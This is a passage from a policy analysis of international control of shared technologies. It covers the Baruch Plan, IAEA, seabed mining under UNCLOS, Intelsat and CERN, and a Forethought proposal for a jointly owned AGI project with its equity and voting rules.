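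Secrecy made such beliefs difficult to correct. One military plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the real number in 1947. American leaders might have valued an agreement more if they had known how small their lead was.

Historians believe that Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb from August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

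Espionage hurt the plan mostly by reducing American support for international control. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, while the consultants were writing the plan, though historians disagree about how much the news changed policy.

Even a less hostile Soviet government would have had good reason to distrust the American timetable. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe argue more generally that any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed so much about the Soviet Union that Stalin would have regarded them as a threat to the country's survival.

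Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides, or perhaps Stalin's death in 1945.

The evidence is uneven because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. It also doesn't show how Stalin would have responded to an offer in which the United States gave up something important early, because he never received one. The order of the plan's steps still looks like the most basic obstacle, since it would have been a problem even for two governments that wanted an agreement.

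Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson from the episode. A frightening new technology can turn a proposal that would normally seem naive into official policy, as happened within a year of Hiroshima. But such support can fade quickly. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegation to withdraw from the talks.

The comparison with AI has limits. Governments controlled atomic technology in its early decades, when it had little proven commercial value, whereas private companies lead AI development and already sell it widely. Nuclear activity is also easier to detect than AI development. And a country gains little from more bombs once it can reliably strike back after an attack, while nobody can yet see a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

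### What states shared later

The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957.

The IAEA's main work is safeguards, in which countries declare their nuclear material and inspectors check that none of it has gone missing. This is close to the system the consultants had called hopeless. It has worked better than they predicted, though Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. Through the agency, countries share a narrow control right, the power to check, but ownership and income stay the same. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have these safeguards in mind.

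The agency's statute also gives it a power closer to those in the 1946 plan. It can receive nuclear material from some members and supply it to others, which would give countries a right of access. Members have made little use of this power and have mostly bought fuel from one another or from companies.

Legally, Western Europe went further toward shared ownership. The treaty that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community, makes special fissile material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. But anyone who lawfully holds the material can use and consume it, subject to the treaty's safeguards, and keeps any income from selling power. Euratom's members therefore share the legal title and some supervision, whereas the Authority in the 1946 plan would have used its ownership to decide who got fuel and on what terms.

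Urenco, a company that enriches uranium, is closer to ordinary joint ownership. It belongs to the British and Dutch states and German energy companies. The three countries' governments supervise it and share control under a treaty, and the shareholders share the profits. Enrichment was on the consultants' list of activities too dangerous for any nation to run, yet three countries managed to run it together. They were already allies, however, and their partnership did not keep the technology secret. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme.

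The fuel bank in Kazakhstan shares only access to fuel. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium there, which is suitable for power stations but would need much more enrichment to be used in bombs. A member state whose normal supply is disrupted for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it meets the agency's conditions. The member gets no say over anyone's enrichment plant and no share of the profits, but suppliers have less power to threaten it by cutting off its fuel.

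## What became of the seabed as the common heritage of mankind?

Governments created an authority for the deep ocean floor, though they never created one to own the world's uranium. The International Seabed Authority has managed the seabed on behalf of all humanity since 1994. No mine has opened under its rules, and the United States is preparing to license seabed mining without the Authority.

Miners want the seabed's polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. The nodules lie loose on the ocean floor, several kilometres down. Miners are most interested in the field in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

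### From a speech to a treaty

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, asked other governments to reserve the seabed beyond national borders for peaceful purposes and to use its resources in the interests of mankind. He feared that countries with the right technology would otherwise divide it among themselves and put weapons on it. He also estimated that an international agency could be taking in about $6 billion a year from the seabed by 1975, most of which could go to poor countries. In the official record, the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Pardo acknowledges that Malta's request had astonished some delegations and made others suspicious, and he quotes an American congressman who wanted to know why he had made it.

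The American government was more welcoming at first. In May 1970, President Nixon proposed a treaty under which countries would give up their claims to the deep seabed and treat its resources as a common heritage. That November the American delegate, Senator Pell, said he had long worried that advancing technology would lead to conflict on the ocean floor, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1774th Meeting* (1970).

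In December 1970, the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, the *common heritage of mankind*. In law, this means that no state may own the area and whoever manages it must do so for the benefit of all. The United States and 107 other countries voted in favour, 14 abstained and none voted against.

The declaration created no institution and cost nobody any money. Turning it into a treaty took another twelve years. Meanwhile, coastal states were claiming the more valuable parts of the ocean. The treaty allows each one an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles (370 km), where it alone controls the fish, oil and minerals. Most of the offshore oil that anyone knew how to reach was inside these zones. Pardo complained that little remained of the common heritage except some ugly rocks in the dark.

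### The rules of 1982

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars states from claiming any part of the deep seabed (Articles 136 and 137). All rights in its resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. A miner with a contract from the Authority acquires the nodules it brings up, but not the seabed they came from.

Every party to the Convention is a member of the Authority and has one vote in its Assembly. A Council of 36 states approves contracts. Negotiators gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise, so a private firm would need a contract from an organisation that also competed with it.

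The Enterprise was to get its mining sites by the method in which one child cuts a cake and another chooses a slice. An applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant would get a contract for the other. If the whole area is worth 100 and the applicant splits it 70–30, a well-informed Authority will take the 70, so the applicant does best by splitting it evenly. The applicant also had to hand over its survey data, which gave the Authority a surveyed site without the cost of sending a ship. The method works less well if the applicant leaves something it knows out of the data.

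Every contractor also had to promise to supply its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not find equally good technology on the open market. Developing countries working a reserved site could hold contractors to the same promise. Governments would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.

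The Convention also had detailed rules on income from mining. A contractor would owe at least $1 million a year. Once it was producing, it could pay 5% of the market value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. Or it could pay a smaller charge plus a share of its mining profits, up to 70% for the most profitable mines. The Authority would use this money to cover its costs and share out the rest, with particular attention to developing countries.

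### Why the industrial states refused

In April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. President Reagan announced in July that the United States would not sign. He accepted most of the Convention, including its rules on shipping, but objected to Part XI.

Reagan objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, the limits on production, the voting rules and the way states could amend the system. A review conference would meet fifteen years after commercial mining began. If it failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the parties could change the mining rules for everyone. The US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, was unlikely to accept one that foreign governments could later rewrite.

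Supporters of the Convention could answer that the technology clause was narrow, since a company would have to sell only if the Enterprise could not buy elsewhere, and would be paid fairly. But the company would be equipping a competitor that had interest-free capital, and American taxpayers would have provided the largest share of that capital. American officials also worried about the precedent, because developing countries were asking for similar terms in other negotiations.

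The United States already had an alternative in a 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. Several allies passed similar laws and agreed to respect one another's licences. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that American regulators issued four exploration licences in 1984. Companies gave up two of them in the 1990s, and Lockheed Martin still holds the other two. None of the four led to a mine. Metal prices had fallen, and investors had little reason to finance a site that most governments said belonged to everybody.

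### The concessions of 1994

By late 1993, enough states had ratified the Convention for it to take effect a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The Authority was about to open without the states that had the money and equipment to mine the seabed. Diplomats therefore negotiated the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), which rewrote much of Part XI despite being called an implementing agreement. The UN General Assembly adopted it that July, hoping that all states would participate.

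| Issue | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Mines of its own, with finance from governments | Joint ventures at first, and no duty on governments to pay |
| Technology | Compulsory sale if the open market fails | Open market or joint ventures, with no compulsion |
| Production | A ceiling to protect mines on land | No ceiling |
| Payments | $1 million a year, then rates fixed in the treaty | Rates for the Authority to set, similar to those for mining on land |
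| Council | No permanent American seat | A permanent seat if the United States joins, and blocking power for groups of states |
| Review conference | Amendments binding on everyone | No such power |
| Reserved sites | One of every two sites | The same, but the applicant gets first refusal on a joint venture there |

The Agreement kept the principle of common heritage, the cake-cutting rule and the promise of shared income, but it set no rate for sharing that income. It also moved a good deal of control from the majority to the states with the most at stake. For example, one group on the Council consists of four large consumers or importers of seabed metals, and any three of them can now block a decision.

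Britain, Germany, Japan and most other industrial states then joined. The Convention now has 172 parties, including the European Union. The United States signed the Agreement the day after its adoption, according to the papers President Clinton sent to the Senate, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block approval. The developing countries' concessions, aimed largely at the United States, had won over nearly every other industrial state.

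### Thirty years without a mine

Since 2001 the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts, and one holder later gave up its contract. Seventeen of the 32 cover 1.23 million square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area three times the size of California. Alberts and Alegría found that no company had applied to the Authority for permission to mine and that commercial mining had not begun anywhere. The Authority has therefore had no royalties to share, and the Enterprise has never run a mine.

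The Authority's members still haven't agreed on a mining code, the rules for commercial extraction. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state, tried to hurry them by invoking a clause of the 1994 Agreement that gave the Council two years to finish. The Council missed the deadline. It delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. More than 40 governments, including Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom, want to hold off mining until scientists know more about the damage it would do, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Some of the Authority's members now think that benefiting mankind may mean leaving the metals where they are rather than selling them, as Pardo had assumed it would.

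The reserved sites have not worked as the negotiators expected either. Nauru and Tonga, which had no mining industry, sponsored companies to explore reserved sites. Both companies are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The island states can expect some payment if mining goes ahead, but investors in a foreign company have the main commercial interest. A right of access is little use to a country without the money or equipment to use it, and the 1994 Agreement removed the clause meant to help such countries get the equipment.

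Those two subsidiaries are now suing the Authority. It had named them as possibly failing to comply with their contracts, and they say it did so without notice or explanation. On 18 July 2026, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea unanimously ordered the Authority to give them the information they had requested for its inquiries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The order suggests that the Authority owes its contractors a fair hearing even though it acts for mankind. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the case as the first in which judges have examined the legal limits of the Authority's discretion.

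### The American route since 2025

The Metals Company has also applied to mine under American law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters. His *Executive Order 14285* (2025) says that the United States needs critical minerals from sources that foreign adversaries do not control. It also asks for a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible. The administration was therefore willing to at least study sharing some income, but it refused to let the Authority control the mining.

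The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, changed its rules in January 2026 to let companies apply simultaneously to explore and to mine. It had received 24,441 comments on the proposal, nearly all hostile and many of them copies. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) explains that the United States regards the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea as customary law, which binds every state, but does not accept that Part XI or the 1994 Agreement has that status. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute the legal basis for American permits.

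The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the subsidiary increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Some of this overlaps with areas that the company's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries hold under contracts from the Authority, so the company could end up with claims to the same nodules under both systems. At least six other companies have applied to NOAA.

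None had a permit to mine by late November 2026. NOAA has certified a separate application from The Metals Company to explore about 122,000 square kilometres. Certification means the agency accepts the company's finances, technology and plans, but the company still needs the licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

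The Metals Company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December whether to certify its combined application to explore and mine, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If NOAA certifies it, the agency will prepare an environmental impact statement and take more comments (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). The company hopes to have its permit by the end of March 2027.

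### The Moon and the high seas

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the same principle to the Moon and its natural resources. Its parties promise to set up an international regime for mining when mining is about to become feasible. The General Assembly adopted the Agreement without a vote, but only 17 states were parties after Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. Opponents in the American space industry had followed the seabed talks and did not want a similar authority in space. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own whatever they extract there.

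A newer treaty on marine life in the high seas took effect in January 2026. Its principles include both the common heritage of humankind and the freedom of scientific research on the high seas. The difficult issue was genetic material from marine organisms, which could be useful in medicines. Under the treaty, researchers report what they collect, and they share samples and data. Richer parties pay into a fund at a rate based on their contributions to the treaty's budget, not on sales. Nobody needs a licence from a common owner, and the treaty has no equivalent of the Enterprise. States accepted this sharing of access and a little income much more readily than the Moon Agreement's promise of a future mining regime.

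### Value, timing and outsiders

These cases partly support the idea that states accept common ownership most readily while a resource is worth little. Coastal states kept the oil and fish for themselves and shared the nodules. The 1994 compromise came when metal prices were low and mining seemed decades away, so neither side gave up much that it could use soon. American interest in mining unilaterally returned as officials began to worry about China's hold on critical minerals.

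But nobody was making money from the Moon in 1979 either, and few states joined the Moon Agreement. Pardo also won support for his seabed proposal by promising enormous wealth. A capable state's expected gains from acting alone may therefore matter more than what the resource earns today. That would explain why the Americans supported a vague principle in 1970, when it committed them to very little, but objected once it came with financial terms and voting rules. A few treaties cannot settle whether this explanation is right, particularly since Reagan's general dislike of international economic planning would explain his refusal equally well.

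If the idea is right, it is discouraging for shared control of frontier AI, which investors already value at trillions of dollars, but less so for the agreement that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, under which countries would promise to share a windfall before anyone knew who would receive it. The seabed talks suggest that such a promise would need firm rates and voting rules from the beginning, or the hard bargaining would start after the winner was known.

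The seabed regime has also survived for three decades without the United States. One reason is that a contract from the Authority gives a company a claim that 172 parties recognise, which an American licence cannot do. Lockheed Martin kept its American licences but also acquired contracts from the Authority through a British subsidiary. The Convention forbids its parties to recognise claims made outside the system, so a party that processes nodules mined under an American permit may be breaking its obligations. The Metals Company is considering processing plants overseas as well as new ones in the United States, and American plants would weaken this constraint because the United States is not a party to the Convention.

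No outsider has yet brought up nodules to sell, which would be the regime's hardest test. Even if The Metals Company does so, most of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone will remain untouched, and the other members can keep exploring their own sites. An outsider might do more harm to an AI agreement, because a country that kept training frontier models could overtake the members during negotiations, while nodules stay on the seabed.

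## Why did Intelsat and CERN work?

The International Seabed Authority has never had a mine to supervise. By contrast, governments created the Intelsat consortium in August 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites, and it had its first satellite in orbit by the following April. CERN, the particle physics laboratory at Geneva, has run shared machines since the 1950s. Their success inspired the proposals for an "Intelsat for AGI" and a "CERN for AI", but the two organisations had almost opposite rules.

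### Why the United States wanted partners

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice-President Johnson proposed a Moon landing and a global satellite communications system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States was behind in the space race overall but ahead in communications satellites. A system that reached poor countries would also carry American television to places where Washington feared communism might spread.

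The telephone company AT&T was working on its own system of medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to follow them. Such a network would have suited the busy routes between the United States and Europe. Officials preferred satellites high enough to circle the Earth once a day, which appear to stand still above the equator and need only simple ground stations. They also disliked the idea of AT&T negotiating with foreign governments on its own.

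Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) in 1962, a private company with a legal mandate to build a global system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of its shares and the public bought the other half. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors. On the first day, investors asked for more than the $200 million of shares available, and the company received about $196 million after costs, according to COMSAT (1978). That was almost all of the satellite system's estimated cost, so the United States had both the technology and the money to build it alone.

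But the United States still needed other countries' permission. Foreign governments controlled the land on which most ground stations would stand, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote. A system imposed by Washington would also have been poor propaganda. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology was not good enough. They instead negotiated for access to American technology and a say in how the system was run.

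### What members paid and received

Each government that joined Intelsat signed one agreement, and the government or a telecommunications body it chose signed a second with the financial terms. Both are in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member had a percentage quota that determined how much of the cost it paid, how much of the satellites it owned and how many votes it had.

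Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The American quota was 61%, or $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost. Britain's 8.4% came to $16.8 million, Norway's 0.4% to $800,000 and the Vatican's 0.05% to $100,000. Forethought notes that the estimates also counted very long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which increased the American share.

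Satellite users paid charges that covered running costs, repayment of the capital and a return on it. Members received the repayment and return in proportion to their quotas. Suppose users paid $20 million in a year, with $8 million for running costs and $12 million for capital. A member with 1% of the use and a 1% quota would pay $200,000 and get $120,000 back, for a net cost of $80,000. If the consortium then doubled the capital charge, the member would pay $320,000 and get $240,000 back, so its net cost would not change.

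A member whose quota matched its use had no reason to argue for higher or lower prices. A member that invested heavily but used the satellites little would gain from high prices, at the expense of heavy users with small quotas. The interim quotas could differ from actual use because they came from estimates made before the system existed.

Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, as long as they used them for the shared system. If bids for a contract were equally good, the consortium was supposed to spread the work among countries in rough proportion to their quotas. Each country could own its ground stations and arrange its own telephone service. Members' shares of control and income depended on how much they had invested, but the founders promised all countries access to the satellites.

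### How the votes worked

A committee of members governed Intelsat, and COMSAT managed the system under the committee's direction. COMSAT also held the American votes, so the same company was the largest owner and the manager. The United States alone had the majority of votes cast needed to decide ordinary questions, although enough other members had to attend to make a quorum.

Intelsat set a higher voting threshold for fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, user charges and large contracts. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member, the United States. The United States initially held 61%, so the threshold was 73.5%. The other members held only 39% between them and could not reach it without the United States, which needed at least 12.5% from them.

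An important decision required 12.5 points, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the fifteen European members could block it if they stayed united. After sixty days, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for certain urgent matters, such as launches, particular contracts and the choice of satellite for the first global coverage. The match with the three countries' combined share was probably deliberate, because the United States had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

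New members would reduce everyone's quota by the same proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17%. If they took the full 17% at once, each founder would keep 83% of its share, and the American share would fall from 61.0% to 50.63%.

| Group | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers took 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| European founders | 30.5% | 25.3% |
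| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | 0% | 17.0% |

Forethought gives the United States' starting share as 60.1% and the floor as 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because 60.1 × 0.83 is 49.9, which would have left the United States without a majority. The 61.0% figure comes from the list of quotas attached to the agreement, which adds up to exactly 100%.

The cap on newcomers protected American control of ordinary decisions, which needed only a majority. The American veto over the fourteen important matters did not depend on the cap. To overcome that veto, the other members needed combined votes 12.5 points above the American share, which would have had to fall to 43.75%.

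Europe lost more influence when newcomers joined than the table might suggest. Once the newcomers held 17% of the votes, the United States could get the extra 12.5 points it needed from them and pass an important decision without European support. Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously, though governments that knew how a vote would end may have had good reason to compromise beforehand.

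### Interim terms and definitive ones

The Europeans accepted this arrangement partly because it was temporary. The committee had to report on permanent terms by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Any new agreement had to protect existing investments, let all members contribute to general policy and be open to every member of the UN's International Telecommunication Union.

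Both sides expected Europe's position to strengthen as the American technical lead shrank. The United States mainly wanted control over the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up influence afterwards. Its negotiators still hoped to make the interim period last as long as possible. The United States had proposals for the permanent terms by October 1967, according to *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*.

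The conference opened in February 1969 and finished in May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. The delay favoured the United States because the interim terms stayed in force until then, though it eventually made substantial concessions.

Under the new terms in INTELSAT (1971), the organisation recalculated each member's investment share every March from its use of the satellites over the previous six months. This corrected the drift between quotas and use. Every member had at least a small share, and members could pass part of their obligation to invest to others willing to take it on.

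No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new Board of Governors. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors. For example, if the United States had been entitled to 52% and there were twenty other governors, each of them would have received an extra 0.6 percentage points.

The board could approve an important decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. The United States, with 40% of the votes, could block the first route by itself but needed three allies to block the second.

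Two larger bodies gave each member one vote but left most of the practical decisions to the board. COMSAT kept a management contract for six years, and then Intelsat's own staff took over COMSAT's duties. The agreements also let members build their own satellite systems. Members had to consult Intelsat first, but its findings were only recommendations.

This promise of new talks was less threatening to the United States than the review conference in the 1982 seabed treaty, because no country had to sign what the talks produced.

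### The network and its end

COMSAT ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, from Hughes Aircraft four months before Intelsat existed. The satellite could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing but about two years later than its founders had hoped.

Intelsat originally listed nineteen member countries, and its agreement took effect immediately for eleven of them, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). By 1977 it had more than a hundred members. According to COMSAT's 1978 anniversary booklet, Intelsat carried about two-thirds of all transoceanic communications, and the price of a call from New York to London had fallen from $12 to $5 or less. The booklet does not separate the effect of satellites from other causes. Intersputnik, the Soviet Union's rival system, was small by comparison,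 although its founding agreement emphasised the independence of states.

Intelsat began competing with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, then lost much of its telephone business to undersea fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its rules made this competition harder to survive, because it had to charge the same price for the same kind of use everywhere. When it cut prices on busy routes to keep customers, it also had to cut them for poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more.

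Rich countries gradually lost interest in keeping Intelsat public. The United States also had less reason to spend money on winning over poor countries after the Cold War. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after good alternatives had emerged, ending 37 years of joint ownership.

### CERN's rules

European governments also began CERN with a temporary arrangement. In February 1952 they agreed to set up a council to plan a laboratory, and in July 1953 they opened CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) for signature. It took effect in September 1954. Unlike Intelsat's interim committee, the first council was mainly a planning body, so its members did not have to divide ownership of a working system.

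CERN's members contribute according to national income, averaged over three years, and the governing council revises the scale every three years. It can cap any member's share of a programme's cost and reduce poorer members' contributions. Each state has one vote, whatever it contributes. A simple majority decides most questions, but budgets need two-thirds of the votes, and all members must agree to admit a new one.

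| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Fixed quotas based on expected use | Shares based on recent use | National income |
| Votes | In proportion to quotas | In proportion to use, up to 40%, on the board | One per state |
| Return on investment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use by armed forces | No general ban | Separate military systems allowed | No military work |

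Rich countries joined CERN even though they pay much more than poor ones for the same vote, partly because they could limit what they paid for. A member has to take part in at least one of CERN's basic programmes but can stay out of others. Only the members taking part in a programme vote on its details.

Control of CERN is also worth less than control of a satellite network. The Convention requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, so a country that loses a vote about an experiment can still read the results. CERN has no product whose profits members could fight over, and it gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which a member of its staff invented.

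The Convention also says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". Members need not share information if they think doing so would harm their security. The military ban was still in the Convention when Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2025), reprinted it.

When CERN wanted a much larger accelerator in the 1960s, it needed room for a second laboratory. The council chose to amend the Convention rather than create a new organisation, according to a paper from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. Every member had to accept the amendments, which took effect in 1971. CERN's members were therefore able to change their terms even though each had a veto.

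### Which explanations hold up?

The American wish for partners explains a lot about Intelsat, including its end, since American support weakened when the political reasons for the system disappeared. It does not explain CERN, which had no comparable leader. Such a wish was also not enough for the atomic plan of 1946, which, unlike Intelsat, needed the Soviet Union to join.

Keeping the negotiations small probably made Intelsat faster to create. Within a month of the 1962 law, American officials had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. They thought the Soviet Union might use the UN to delay an agreement. The European governments then negotiated as a bloc, which reduced the number of parties further, and the agreements were ready two years after the law passed. The seabed talks involved far more countries and took much longer.

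But the United States had chosen its partners partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. Intelsat's founders may have agreed quickly because they wanted similar things, not just because there were few of them. Many other countries later joined on terms they had not negotiated. The UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* (1964) lists Algeria, Cameroon and Ethiopia among the parties to the interim financial agreement.

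Terms that could change later helped because everyone expected the leader to become weaker. If a leader expects its advantage to grow, it has less reason to trade future control for a quick agreement, and weaker countries have less reason to think waiting will help them. The American share of world AI compute has been rising, so an interim agreement on AI might be harder to reach.

The best explanation for the success of both organisations is that every member benefited. Norway could have a share in a global satellite system for less than a million dollars, and CERN's smaller members could use accelerators they would have struggled to build alone. The seabed regime has given its members no comparable income or service. But this explanation is somewhat obvious, since governments seldom join a voluntary organisation unless they expect to gain from it. It also gives founders no guidance on how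 to divide votes, which Intelsat and CERN did in opposite ways.

Neither organisation shows that countries can share a technology that their armed forces want to keep to themselves. CERN avoided military work altogether. Intelsat carried civilian traffic while armed forces set up their own classified systems, and the 1971 agreement exempted systems built solely for national security. American arms-export rules also made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military systems. Separating civilian and military uses would be harder for frontier AI, because the same model can write commercial software and help plan a cyberattack.

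## How would states own and run an AGI project together?

The most detailed plan for a shared AGI project, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on Intelsat. It names the founding states, divides the equity among them and ends with a draft treaty in plain English. The plan includes numbers that readers can test, though the author calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

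The plan sets a high bar for AGI, requiring a system to be both as capable as people at every level of expertise and cheaper than they are. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met this standard.

### Nine founders

Forethought proposes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as founders because they already share secret intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would also be founders because the chip industry depends on them. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to take part. China and Taiwan could both buy equity later, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

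| Holder | Equity | How they get it | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion | Yes |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Free | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Buy it in stages | Governments only |

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved it and checked that it could not meaningfully automate AI research. A country outside the project would be *in good standing* if it kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It could then buy restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and collect part of the profits, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Any other non-member would lose all AI-related trade.

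Under the draft treaty, only members could buy frontier chips, a category that starts with Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A non-member in good standing would therefore depend on the project for advanced AI, much as a subscriber depends on an AI company today.

The project would own its models but pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The leaders of every founding state would have access to off switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model files, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These precautions are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists, though they depend on engineers being able to make them work.

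Forethought lists bureaucracy among its main worries, since a slow project could fall behind its rivals or make dangerous mistakes. Hiring an existing laboratory should help, because the engineers would still work for a company. But governments would still vote on which company to hire and whether to deploy each model.

The plan could also speed up the race towards AGI, because the project would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The author accepts this and would gladly have AGI sooner if its developers could slow down or stop at crucial moments. This depends on the project having a large lead. If a Chinese laboratory were close behind, the members would have sped up AI development without gaining much time to pause. Forethought concedes that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a UN project to include China, and that leaving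 China out could lead to racing or conflict.

As with Intelsat, the first treaty would be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members could expect the American lead in satellites to shrink before they renegotiated. The smaller members of an AGI project could not count on that, because by then whoever ran it might have a technology that made everyone else's consent less important.

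### Who could pass or block a decision

Members vote in proportion to their equity, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority. With 52% of the equity, the United States could pass any of these decisions even if every other member objected.

Major decisions include choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing its files, admitting or excluding members, and amending the treaty. The list does not include the size or timing of training runs, although members would have to adopt a safety policy by a two-thirds vote.

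A major decision also needs two-thirds of the votes, or 66.7%. The founders together hold 67%, so they could pass one on their own with only a third of a percentage point to spare. If Germany or Japan disagreed, the other founders would need votes from outside the group. The United States could block any major decision alone, but the other eight founders hold only 15% between them and would need more than 18 percentage points from other shareholders to do so.

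In Forethought's summary of the plan, these eight have much more power, because major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine could then block a major decision, and New Zealand's vote would count as much as Germany's. The draft treaty omits this requirement, so the United States could pass a major decision without any other founder if it found another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, perhaps from a single rich government that had bought 15% of the equity.

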